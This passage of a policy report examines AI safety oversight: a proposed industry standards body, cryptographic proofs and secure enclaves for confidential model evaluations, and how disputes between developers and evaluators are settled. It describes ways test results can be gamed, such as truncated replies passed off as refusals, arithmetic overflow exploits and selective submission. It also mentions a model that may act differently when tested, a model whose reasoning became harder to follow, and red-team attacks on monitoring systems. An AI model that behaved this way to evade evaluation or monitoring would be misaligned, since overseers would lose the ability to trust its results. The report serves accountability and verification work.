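- set rules for reporting safety incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out promises they have already made
- accredit auditors

The planners had not decided whether the body would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. They did not expect the first round to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards could later apply to models that reached a capability threshold.

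Hassabis had hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had opened. The White House Accord commits its signatories, which include Meta, Nvidia and xAI, to meet regularly and develop standards. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord neither specifies what an auditor must test nor names any auditors.

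### What the body could do, and what it lacks

The best argument for the plan is that the companies have the money and the people. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Hassabis wrote that the funding would have to be substantial and come mostly from industry, to attract expert staff and pay for large-scale testing. Some of the planners doubt that CAISI's present resources are enough. An industry body could also replace a leaked or outdated test faster than a legislature could amend a law. Even an agreed definition of a refusal would let the hospital compare the three companies' claims.

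The plan is weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. No such law requires developers to join the AI body, and its enforcement powers remain unknown. A developer that failed a test could leave. As in the model of the medieval law merchant, leaving would hurt the developer only if customers refused to buy from companies outside the scheme. If large buyers trusted the body's certificate, they could create that pressure by requiring it in their contracts.

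Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She wants agreed measurements, a way to tell affected outsiders about failures, and a duty to fix the problems that tests find. The companies could agree on measurements by themselves, but a duty to fix problems is harder because a voluntary body would have to enforce it against its own funders.

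### Would the founders write rules for themselves?

A body that the largest companies control could set standards too high for others to meet or too low to constrain its founders. Critics have mostly worried about standards that are too high. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. David Sacks made a similar charge of "regulatory capture" against Amodei's later proposals for legislation, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Sacks said that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but developers of small custom models can't.

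The arithmetic partly supports him. A $1 million assessment costs 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $10 million. Fees that rise with revenue would fix much of this, as would exempting models that can't do anything very dangerous. Size alone is a poor basis for an exemption, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

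Outsiders would find it harder to notice standards that are too low. The founders could choose tests that their models already pass, or set the pass mark just below their current scores. Because the body would also accredit auditors, it could make a strict auditor's work harder. Its choice of advisers may also create conflicts of interest. 李 reports that the planners considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, though it is unclear whether they approached her. She is clearly qualified, but METR might need accreditation from the body she advised. A board with an independent majority would reduce these risks, and publishing the reasons for each pass mark would help outsiders notice a lenient one.

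### When cooperation becomes an antitrust problem

Competitors who agree on rules can also break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements that restrict competition. Some people in the industry want an exemption for work on safety. Hanley and Rao call that request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the views of current and former officials, who are mostly sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

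The antitrust risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they did not exchange prices, output or business plans. By analogy, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably share requests that got past their filters and build a common test from them. An agreement not to release new models before March would be much riskier, because it would delay competing products and the 2014 statement doesn't clearly protect it. Hassabis's idea of a coordinated slowdown would carry the same kind of risk.

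The companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out. Stanley Woodward, who now heads its antitrust division, has said that any leading AI company with a concern would get a meeting. A narrow plan to share test questions, with each company still deciding when to release its own models, would have a good chance of approval. It would also give buyers most of what they need from a common test, since they need comparable results more than an agreed release schedule.

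## Can a developer prove a test result without showing the model?

A common test is useful only while its questions stay secret, and developers want to keep their weights secret too. Suppose an auditor has written 2,000 dangerous requests to check the hospital's 99% claim. Either the auditor sends them to the developer's servers or the developer sends its weights to the auditor, and the sender risks a leak. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes every earlier outside evaluation as a choice about which side takes this risk.

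Researchers have developed three ways to reduce it. The developer can attach a mathematical proof to the score, both sides can load their secrets into a protected part of a processor, or two parties can run the same test and let a referee settle any difference.

### Fixing the model and the test in advance

Each method relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Its author can't change the contents later, and nobody else can read them until the author opens it. Commitments usually use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one of the model's weights produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same number.

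In the hospital's case, the developer publishes the hash of its weights on Monday. The auditor publishes the hash of a file containing the 2,000 requests, the agreed meaning of "refusal" and the pass mark. The file also contains a long random string, so that nobody can guess the other contents and confirm the guess by hashing it. If the auditor later shows a judge the file, the judge can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody made the questions harder after seeing the answers.

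Commitments alone do not show that the answers came from Monday's model. The developer could publish one hash and run something else.

### Proving the score mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof can close that gap. It convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it, in this case the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrated the approach on models that ranged from simple regressions to a small language model. For the hospital's test, it would have four steps:

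1. **Translation.** The developer turns the model into a long list of equations, and publishes the hash of its weights and a key for checking proofs.
2. **Test.** The developer runs the model on the requests and records the answers.
3. **Proof.** For each answer, the developer computes a proof that weights with the published hash turn this request into this answer.
4. **Score.** The auditor checks the proofs and counts the refusals. The developer can also prove the count itself and keep the individual answers private.

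The auditor can catch a false result with a random check instead of repeating the whole calculation. Most of a language model's computing is multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose the developer multiplies the grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the grid with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims that the result has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. The auditor picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and multiplies the second grid by them, which gives (27, 37). Multiplying the first grid by (27, 37) gives (101, 229). But multiplying the developer's claimed result by the same 3 and 2 gives (101, 231), so the claim is false.

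This saves a lot of work on larger grids. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 grids the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes about three million. If the auditor draws each random number from a million possibilities, a false result has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

An auditor who can't see the weights can't do this sum directly. In a real proof, the developer commits to the numbers in its calculation, and further cryptography lets the auditor confirm the random check without learning those numbers. The software derives the random numbers for the check from the commitments, so the developer has to fix its own numbers before it knows how the auditor will check them.

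The method hides the weights from the auditor, but the developer still sees the test questions because it needs them to run the model. The auditor can withhold the questions until the developer has committed to its weights. This stops the developer from tuning that model to the test, but the developer could still train its next model on the questions, so the auditor would need new ones every time.

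### How fast proofs have become

Until recently, proofs were too slow for a model as large as the hospital's. According to *TopLoc* (2025), an earlier method takes about 23 days to prove one 2,000-token reply. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a faster system but demonstrated it on GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

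Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system from the company MoonMath.ai. The table compares them with slower systems. It uses measurements from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) for DeepProve, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) for zkLLM, and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) for VerInf. The tasks and hardware differ, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

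| Proof system | Model | Measured proving time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds for 16 tokens, without a GPU |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens, on one GPU |

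Infobae adds that the start-up Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second on another model but has not published its code. Noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* says Attestable labels its benchmarks alpha results.

With Sable, proving an answer still takes 41 to 50 times as much computing as producing it, and with FlashProve it takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much. But at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, proving all 2,000 of the auditor's requests would cost $128, a tiny fraction of the price of a $1 million audit. Proving every answer that the hospital's doctors receive would be much harder to justify, because it would raise the assistant's computing costs dozens of times over.

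Sable is a poor choice for the hospital's developer, however, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal the model's weights. At one proof per request, the developer would reach that number within ten tests of 2,000 requests. He therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve hides the weights, but it handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, so a long medical record or an attack spread over many messages wouldn't fit. It works only on mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

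*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that trades some certainty for speed. The developer commits to all the numbers in a run, then opens a few randomly chosen paths through them for inspection. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B. An inspection could miss a small change outside the opened paths, and each one reveals some of the weights.

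### Ways to pass with a false proof

An auditor who accepts a zero-knowledge proof must trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, but not the developer. FlashProve uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning, to prove that its protocol is sound. But according to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The fast checker meant for daily use has agreed with the slower Lean checker on every test proof.

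To save time, proof systems often use clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again after reaching a limit. On a 12-hour clock, 15 counts as 3, so 7 + 8 = 3. A dishonest developer could exploit this to change the model's calculation and still pass the check. Sable prevents this by also proving that the relevant numbers stay below the limit.

A valid proof can also cover less than a reader expects. FlashProve's main benchmark proved only one generated token per request, though an optional setting checks every token in a reply by a looser rule. Solberg points out that FlashProve would accept a truncated reply as a complete one. In a test of refusals, if the assistant wrote "I shouldn't help with this, but here is the method", a developer could cut the sentence at the comma and present the first part as a refusal. Solberg is promoting a rival system, but an auditor should take the warning seriously.

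FlashProve is still a research prototype. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that its public code is labeled an unmaintained research artifact and that Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services. Anthropic hopes the work will help with "tooling for auditors and regulators", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

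### Why the same model can give two different answers

Checking a calculation exactly is also difficult because two computers can both run it correctly and get different results. AI chips round their results as they go, so the order of additions can change the answer. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 0.4 if it adds 1,000 and −1,000 first and then 0.4. If it adds −1,000 and 0.4 first, it rounds −999.6 to −1,000, and adding 1,000 then gives 0.

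Different chips add numbers in different orders, and even a single chip may change the order when it handles more requests at once. The resulting differences in output values are tiny, but occasionally one changes the next token, which may change every token after it.

FlashProve and Sable avoid the problem by proving a version of the model rewritten to use only whole numbers. The rewritten model sometimes chooses a different next token from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B did so in 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick did so in 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at 6.8%, a 100-token reply would have less than a 0.1% chance of matching throughout, if the differences were independent. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every position.

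Different words can be equally good. On benchmarks of general knowledge and school mathematics, the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. But those benchmarks do not measure refusals. If the developer proves that the whole-number assistant refuses 99.5% of the requests and then supplies the ordinary one, the hospital has no proof about the assistant it uses.

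*TopLoc* instead tolerates small numerical differences. It stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and works across different types of GPU. But whoever checks the result needs a copy of the model, so the method can't help a developer that wants to keep its weights secret.

### Running the test in protected hardware

Some processors can create a protected area called an enclave, whose memory they encrypt so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to keep both the weights and the questions secret. In the hospital's case:

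1. **Program.** The parties publish the basic program that the enclave will run, so that anyone can inspect it.
2. **Identity.** The enclave starts and creates an encryption key. The processor signs a report, the hardware attestation, that names the program and the key.
3. **Loading.** The developer and the auditor each check the report. The developer then encrypts its weights for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the questions and grading code.
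4. **Test.** The enclave runs the 2,000 requests and releases only the overall score. This also limits what malicious grading code could leak about the weights.
5. **Record.** The processor signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the grading code and the questions to the score, and the parties publish it in a public log.

The weights stay hidden from the auditor and the questions from the developer. But both sides see only a single score, so if the assistant fails, neither can read the failed answers to find out why.

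Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. Their enclaves had no GPU, so the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. If the hospital's test required a million tokens, it would cost $58 and take more than six days. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounted for the rest. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the total overhead to as little as five times.

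Everyone involved must trust the hardware maker, which was Amazon's cloud business in the prototype. Researchers have found attacks on enclaves that infer secrets from side effects such as timing, interfere with the processor, or make it treat two memory addresses as one. Once an attack is known, users can reject attestations from vulnerable versions, but nobody can take back weights that have already leaked.

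Running the test on hardware from several makers would make a false score less likely but a leak more likely, because a cheat would have to defeat every maker's hardware while a thief would have to defeat only one's. If each of three makers had an independent 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw, there would be about a 0.01% chance that all three were flawed and a 14% chance that at least one was.

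### From a trial with GPT-2 to a government test of Gemini

Enclaves have already moved beyond laboratory prototypes. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AISI tried a joint evaluation with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for sharing confidential data. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* explains that they used GPT-2, an open model, as a stand-in for Anthropic's own. The biology questions were also public, so the trial tested the software without putting any secrets at risk.

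On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of a private Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in enclaves with GPUs. The two evaluators were AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark, and the Institute used its own. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator saw the model's weights, and Google DeepMind did not see the prompts or the model's responses.

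This appears to be the closest that any of the three methods has come to a real audit, and it shows that a developer and a government institute can agree on the arrangements. It was still a fairly easy case. Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, so "frontier-class" somewhat overstates it. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on attestations to protect their questions from Google. Google's announcement gives no scores or costs and refers readers to a technical report.

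NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes a US government agreement to research evaluations in which models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential.

### Two computations and a referee

Repeating the test would be simpler than either proofs or enclaves if the developer trusted somebody with a copy of the model. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, show how to settle a disagreement between two such computations cheaply. Suppose the developer reports 4 failures in 2,000 requests, and a government laboratory with the same model reports 10. They would proceed as follows:

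1. Each side sends the referee hashes of its intermediate results, in order.
2. The referee finds the first step at which the hashes differ, perhaps while the model was answering request 731.
3. Each side sends hashes of the individual operations within that step. The referee finds the first operation where both sides started from the same numbers but got different results.
4. The referee recomputes that one operation and rejects the side that got it wrong.

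The referee may need only dozens of megabytes of memory for this, so an ordinary computer would do. The same method can check training. The two sides save checkpoints and rerun only the disputed part. If they divide the run into 20 parts, then divide the disputed part into 20, and so on, they rerun 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + … of the work, or about 5%. A developer could use this to support a claim that it trained a model on a dataset containing no pathogen research.

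Rounding differences could make two honest parties disagree, and the referee would wrongly reject one of them. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote software that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. The software slowed a one-billion-parameter Llama model by around 60%. Two parties would together use about 3.2 times the computing of one ordinary run, far less than a zero-knowledge proof needs.

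The result is reliable if at least one of the two parties is honest. If both report the same false score, the referee has no dispute to settle. If they report different false scores, the referee catches one party but accepts the other's score. The referee can only settle disputes about arithmetic, so people still have to decide whether a partial answer counts as a refusal.

### Which method suits the hospital?

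| | Zero-knowledge proof | Protected hardware | Two parties and a referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the weights secret? | Yes | Yes | No, the second party has them |
| Are the questions secret from the developer? | No | Yes | No |
| What must users trust? | Cryptography and the checking software | The hardware maker and the enclave's program | At least one of the two parties |
| Largest model with published results | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | A Llama model with one billion parameters, for the measured slowdown |
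| Computing or money, compared with an ordinary run | 72 to 94 times (FlashProve) | 48 times, without a GPU | About 3.2 times |
| Main weakness | Software errors and gaps in what the proof covers | Attacks on the hardware | Collusion |

Protected hardware suits the hospital's test best because it is the only option that keeps both secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would be better for public questions, or for a result that people may want to check years later without relying on a hardware maker. The referee makes most sense when a government laboratory already holds the weights.

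### What a proven score leaves open

Proving a test result doesn't show that the test was good. If the auditor's 2,000 requests were all obviously dangerous, the developer could prove a perfect score for an assistant that helps anyone who rewords a request. The assistant might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and the proof would still be valid. A proof about the model also doesn't cover a separate filter unless the developer includes the filter in the calculation.

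Proofs don't prevent selective submission either. The developer could test many versions of the assistant and publish only the proof for the best one, and every number in that proof would be correct. The auditor would still have to make the developer register each version in advance and publish every result.

Finally, the proof shows only that weights with a certain hash achieved the score. The hospital still needs evidence that the assistant answering its doctors uses those weights. South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge the developer to prove which model produced a particular answer, but this covers only the answers they challenge.

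## Who decides when developer and evaluator disagree?

Even with a proven record of every answer, the hospital's developer might count 10 failures in 2,000 requests while an auditor who treats partial answers as failures counts 50. Someone then has to decide which figure the hospital can rely on.

In many trades, an arbitrator settles disputes between developers and evaluators. An arbitrator is a private judge whose decision both sides agree in advance to accept. As of early December 2026, no arbitration body exists for AI safety. JAMS, an American company that runs private arbitrations, introduced rules for AI disputes in 2024, but they contain no standard for judging whether a model is safe. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would accredit auditors, but its reported tasks don't include ruling on disputes between auditors and developers.

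### Four kinds of dispute

Developers and evaluators can disagree about more than test results, and different disputes need different judges. For example, an expert who can check a count of a model's refusals may not know how to interpret a contract.

| Dispute | In the hospital's case | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|
| Is the finding correct? | Did the assistant fail 10 times or 50? | Nobody. Each side states its view, if the evaluator is free to publish, and the developer decides whether to act |
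| May the developer withhold a passage? | Can it remove sample answers from the auditor's report? | The developer, within the limits of its contract |
| Did the evaluator have enough access? | Did the auditor need the filter's logs? | The developer decides what to share, and the evaluator decides what it can conclude |
| Did somebody break a contract or promise? | Did the developer skip a retest it had promised? | A court, or an arbitrator if the contract names one. A public promise may have no judge except public opinion |

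In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold the company had set for itself, which METR thought the models had plausibly crossed. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Neither METR nor Cotra can make Anthropic agree, and the company has said it will publish its own analysis of where it stands.

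On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how a dispute over withheld evidence might arise. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It could redact anything non-public, a much broader right than it has over reports by METR's embedded team, whose work is separate. METR could publish its main conclusions, say whether they depended on redacted material, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

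Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, publishing the explanation would increase the danger METR was measuring. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping it secret. No neutral person had the job of weighing these two reasons for secrecy.

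OpenAI had even more control over METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. Evaluators may also avoid disputes. In its pilot assessment of four companies, METR let participants exit silently and set itself a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, because it relies on good working relationships with developers. The few disagreements that become public are therefore a poor guide to how many occur.

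### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

The investigation had already caused a disagreement about access. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, research vice president Mia Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak feared METR would see too little. OpenAI settled the matter itself by allowing a limited inquiry.

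On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made its reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR with the Hugging Face investigation. They asked to see the employees' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some of them had set messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters, and the three employees say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

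The employees say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

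Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. In a second statement, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found a serious breach beyond anything the employees had described, and denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns. OpenAI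 later said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it had no problem with Wang's email access itself. It has not published details of the alleged violations.

Between those two statements, on 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR.

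That fear has not come true. METR's *Updates* records a 22 October report by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, who spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. In November, OpenAI signed up METR as one of four assessors.

The public evidence can't show which account of the dismissals is right. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated against critics would have a strong reason to deny it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that a company with good grounds for the dismissals might be unable to share them for legal and ethical reasons. Either way, the remaining employees can't tell which conversations could get them fired.

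### What an arbiter would have had to settle

An arbiter would have needed answers to at least four questions:

- **Permission.** Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss a proposal about keeping models' reasoning readable with Greenblatt. What did that permission cover?
- **Channel.** Did a written rule forbid employees to use Signal with evaluators, and did OpenAI enforce it against everyone?
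- **Content.** Did any message contain confidential information? Korbak calls disappearing messages normal security practice, and they do protect secrets from thieves. They also destroy evidence that could clear an innocent sender.
- **Motive.** Would OpenAI have dismissed somebody who did the same things but never criticised the company?

The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An agreed channel could do that and also preserve the evidence. For example, staff and evaluators could use one messaging system, and when they ask what they may share, a named person could answer within a day. A neutral party would hold an encrypted copy of the messages and open it only in a dispute. Managers couldn't browse it, so employees would have less reason to move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

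Such a channel could have resolved the questions about permission, channel and content, but it couldn't have established motive. A panel for disputes between developers and evaluators would normally have no power over dismissals, so the employees would still need a court or an employment arbitrator.

### How the grain trade handles disputed quality

Grain traders have had a working system for a long time. The Grain and Feed Trade Association (Gafta), based in London, publishes standard contracts for grain and animal feed, along with rules for sampling (No. 124) and arbitration (No. 125). The details depend on the contract, but a dispute about quality broadly follows these steps:

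1. **Sampling.** The buyer and seller each appoint a superintendent, an independent inspector from a register that Gafta maintains. The superintendents take small amounts throughout loading or unloading and mix them.
2. **Sealing.** They divide the mixture into several matching samples and seal them, so that neither side can swap one later.
3. **First analysis.** An approved laboratory tests one sample by an agreed method.
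4. **Further analysis.** Either side can ask another laboratory to test a second sealed sample. If the results are too far apart, a third laboratory can test another, and the average of the two closest results counts.
5. **Arbitration.** If they still disagree, one or three arbitrators who know the trade decide. Claims about quality have to start within weeks. The loser can appeal to a larger board, which hears the case afresh.
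6. **Enforcement.** The winner can ask a court to enforce the award. Gafta can also tell its members which companies have ignored an award, much as the law merchant recorded unpaid judgments.

Suppose a buyer pays $2 million for animal feed that should contain 48% protein, and the contract takes 1% off the price for each missing percentage point. The first laboratory finds 46%, which would cost the seller $40,000. The seller requests another analysis, which finds 47.2%, and a third laboratory finds 47.4%. The price reduction is based on the average of the two closest results, 47.3%, so the seller owes $14,000 and nobody has to decide which laboratory was careless.

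Some contracts make one inspector's certificate final. In *Toepfer v Continental Grain*, an English case from the 1970s, an inspector certified a cargo of wheat as a better grade than it was. He later admitted the mistake, but the court held the buyer to the certificate because the contract had made it final. Traders may accept occasional errors to get a quick decision, since a price reduction can compensate for bad wheat. A hospital shouldn't accept a final certificate for a pathogen filter on those terms, because a price reduction can't compensate for the harm if the filter fails.

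### From sealed grain to a stored model

Developers and auditors could adapt most of these steps to the hospital's assistant.

| Grain trade | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Joint sampling | Both sides record the hash of the weights, the filters and the standing instructions before testing | The developer may change the live service the next day |
| Sealed samples | A neutral party stores an encrypted copy of that exact version | Thieves would want the copy |
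| Laboratory record | Both sides keep the requests, settings, raw answers and grading rules | Some answers are dangerous to store |
| Further analysis | A second evaluator grades the stored answers without seeing the first grades, then runs new tests | Few evaluators are qualified |
| Arbitrators from the trade | A panel with a lawyer, an AI evaluator and an expert on the harm in question | The panel has no settled standard |

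A model is in one way easier to preserve than grain, because its weights can be copied exactly and kept indefinitely, while sealed bags of grain differ slightly from one another and slowly spoil. The copy still needs suitable hardware and the right filters to behave as it did before.

The stored record could settle the hospital's dispute with little work. If a second evaluator grades the same 2,000 answers and also finds 10 complete failures and 40 partial ones, the two sides agree on the facts, and the panel only has to decide whether the contract treats a partial answer as a refusal. If the two sides disagree about whether the stored model produced a particular answer, they could use a refereed computation.

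For new tests, both sides need to agree in advance on how much difference between results they will tolerate. Two honest evaluators who each send 2,000 random requests could easily report 10 and 14 failures by chance, but they would be very unlikely to report 10 and 50. Combining the tests makes sense when the results are as close as 10 and 14, just as grain traders average two close results.

When one evaluator discovers a new way to break the model, a second should try to reproduce the failure, and a reproducible failure should count even if everyone else missed it. Averaging the results would be dangerous. Suppose Apollo finds a jailbreak that works 30% of the time, while two other evaluators never think of it and report no failures. Under the grain rule, the two closest results would count and the jailbreak would be left out of the record.

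### Two ways to make a disagreement public

American securities law requires disclosure of some disagreements between companies and their auditors without requiring anyone to decide who was right. When a listed company changes its auditor, it normally has four business days to report the change. Under Item 304 of Regulation S-K, it must also describe serious disagreements about accounting methods, disclosure, or the scope of the audit from its last two financial years and the months since, including those resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. The former auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account, and the company files the letter publicly.

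A similar rule for AI would cover disputes about access as well as findings. If OpenAI ended its work with METR, for example, it would have to say whether they had disagreed about what METR could examine, and METR could dispute its account. The silent exit that METR offered in its pilot instead keeps such disagreements private. Item 304 also requires a company to disclose certain consultations it had with its new auditor before hiring it, which helps reveal whether the company was looking for a more lenient opinion.

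The rule applies only when the auditor changes, which leaves a large gap. Andersen would not have triggered a report by removing Carl Bass from Enron's work, because it stayed on as auditor. An AI rule should therefore also apply when a developer gets an evaluator's staff removed.

Software security researchers have a different way to stop a company from suppressing a finding. They usually report a flaw privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can mediate if the researcher and the company disagree, and generally publishes 45 days after first trying to contact the company, whether or not a fix exists.

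In 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces each flaw report within a week, naming the company, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. An AI evaluator could likewise announce that it and a developer disagree before anyone rules on the evidence. A publication deadline is harder to copy, because the details of a software flaw become much less dangerous once the company fixes it, but no fix would stop rivals from using the methods that Anthropic redacted.

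### A procedure for contested redactions

An opinion column in Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold when disclosure could cause harm. The public report would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and the existence of a serious disagreement. With deadlines added, the procedure could look like this:

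1. **Before the work starts,** the developer and the evaluator choose a reviewer who has passed security checks and has no business with either of them. They also agree on the permitted grounds for redaction.
2. **By day 5** after receiving the draft, the developer marks each passage it wants to remove, gives a reason, and offers less revealing wording where possible.
3. **By day 7,** the evaluator accepts or contests each request. It can then publish everything that nobody disputes, with a notice that a dispute is under way.
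4. **By day 14,** the reviewer reads the contested passages on the developer's premises and decides whether to publish, withhold or reword each one.
5. **In the final report,** the evaluator says how many redactions the reviewer approved, which conclusions depend on them, and whether it still disagrees.

If the reviewer misses the deadline, the contested passages stay out until the ruling, because the evaluator can restore them later but nobody can take back a published secret. This rule gives developers a reason to contest everything and hope for delay. Charging them a fee for each redaction the reviewer rejects would make weak requests expensive.

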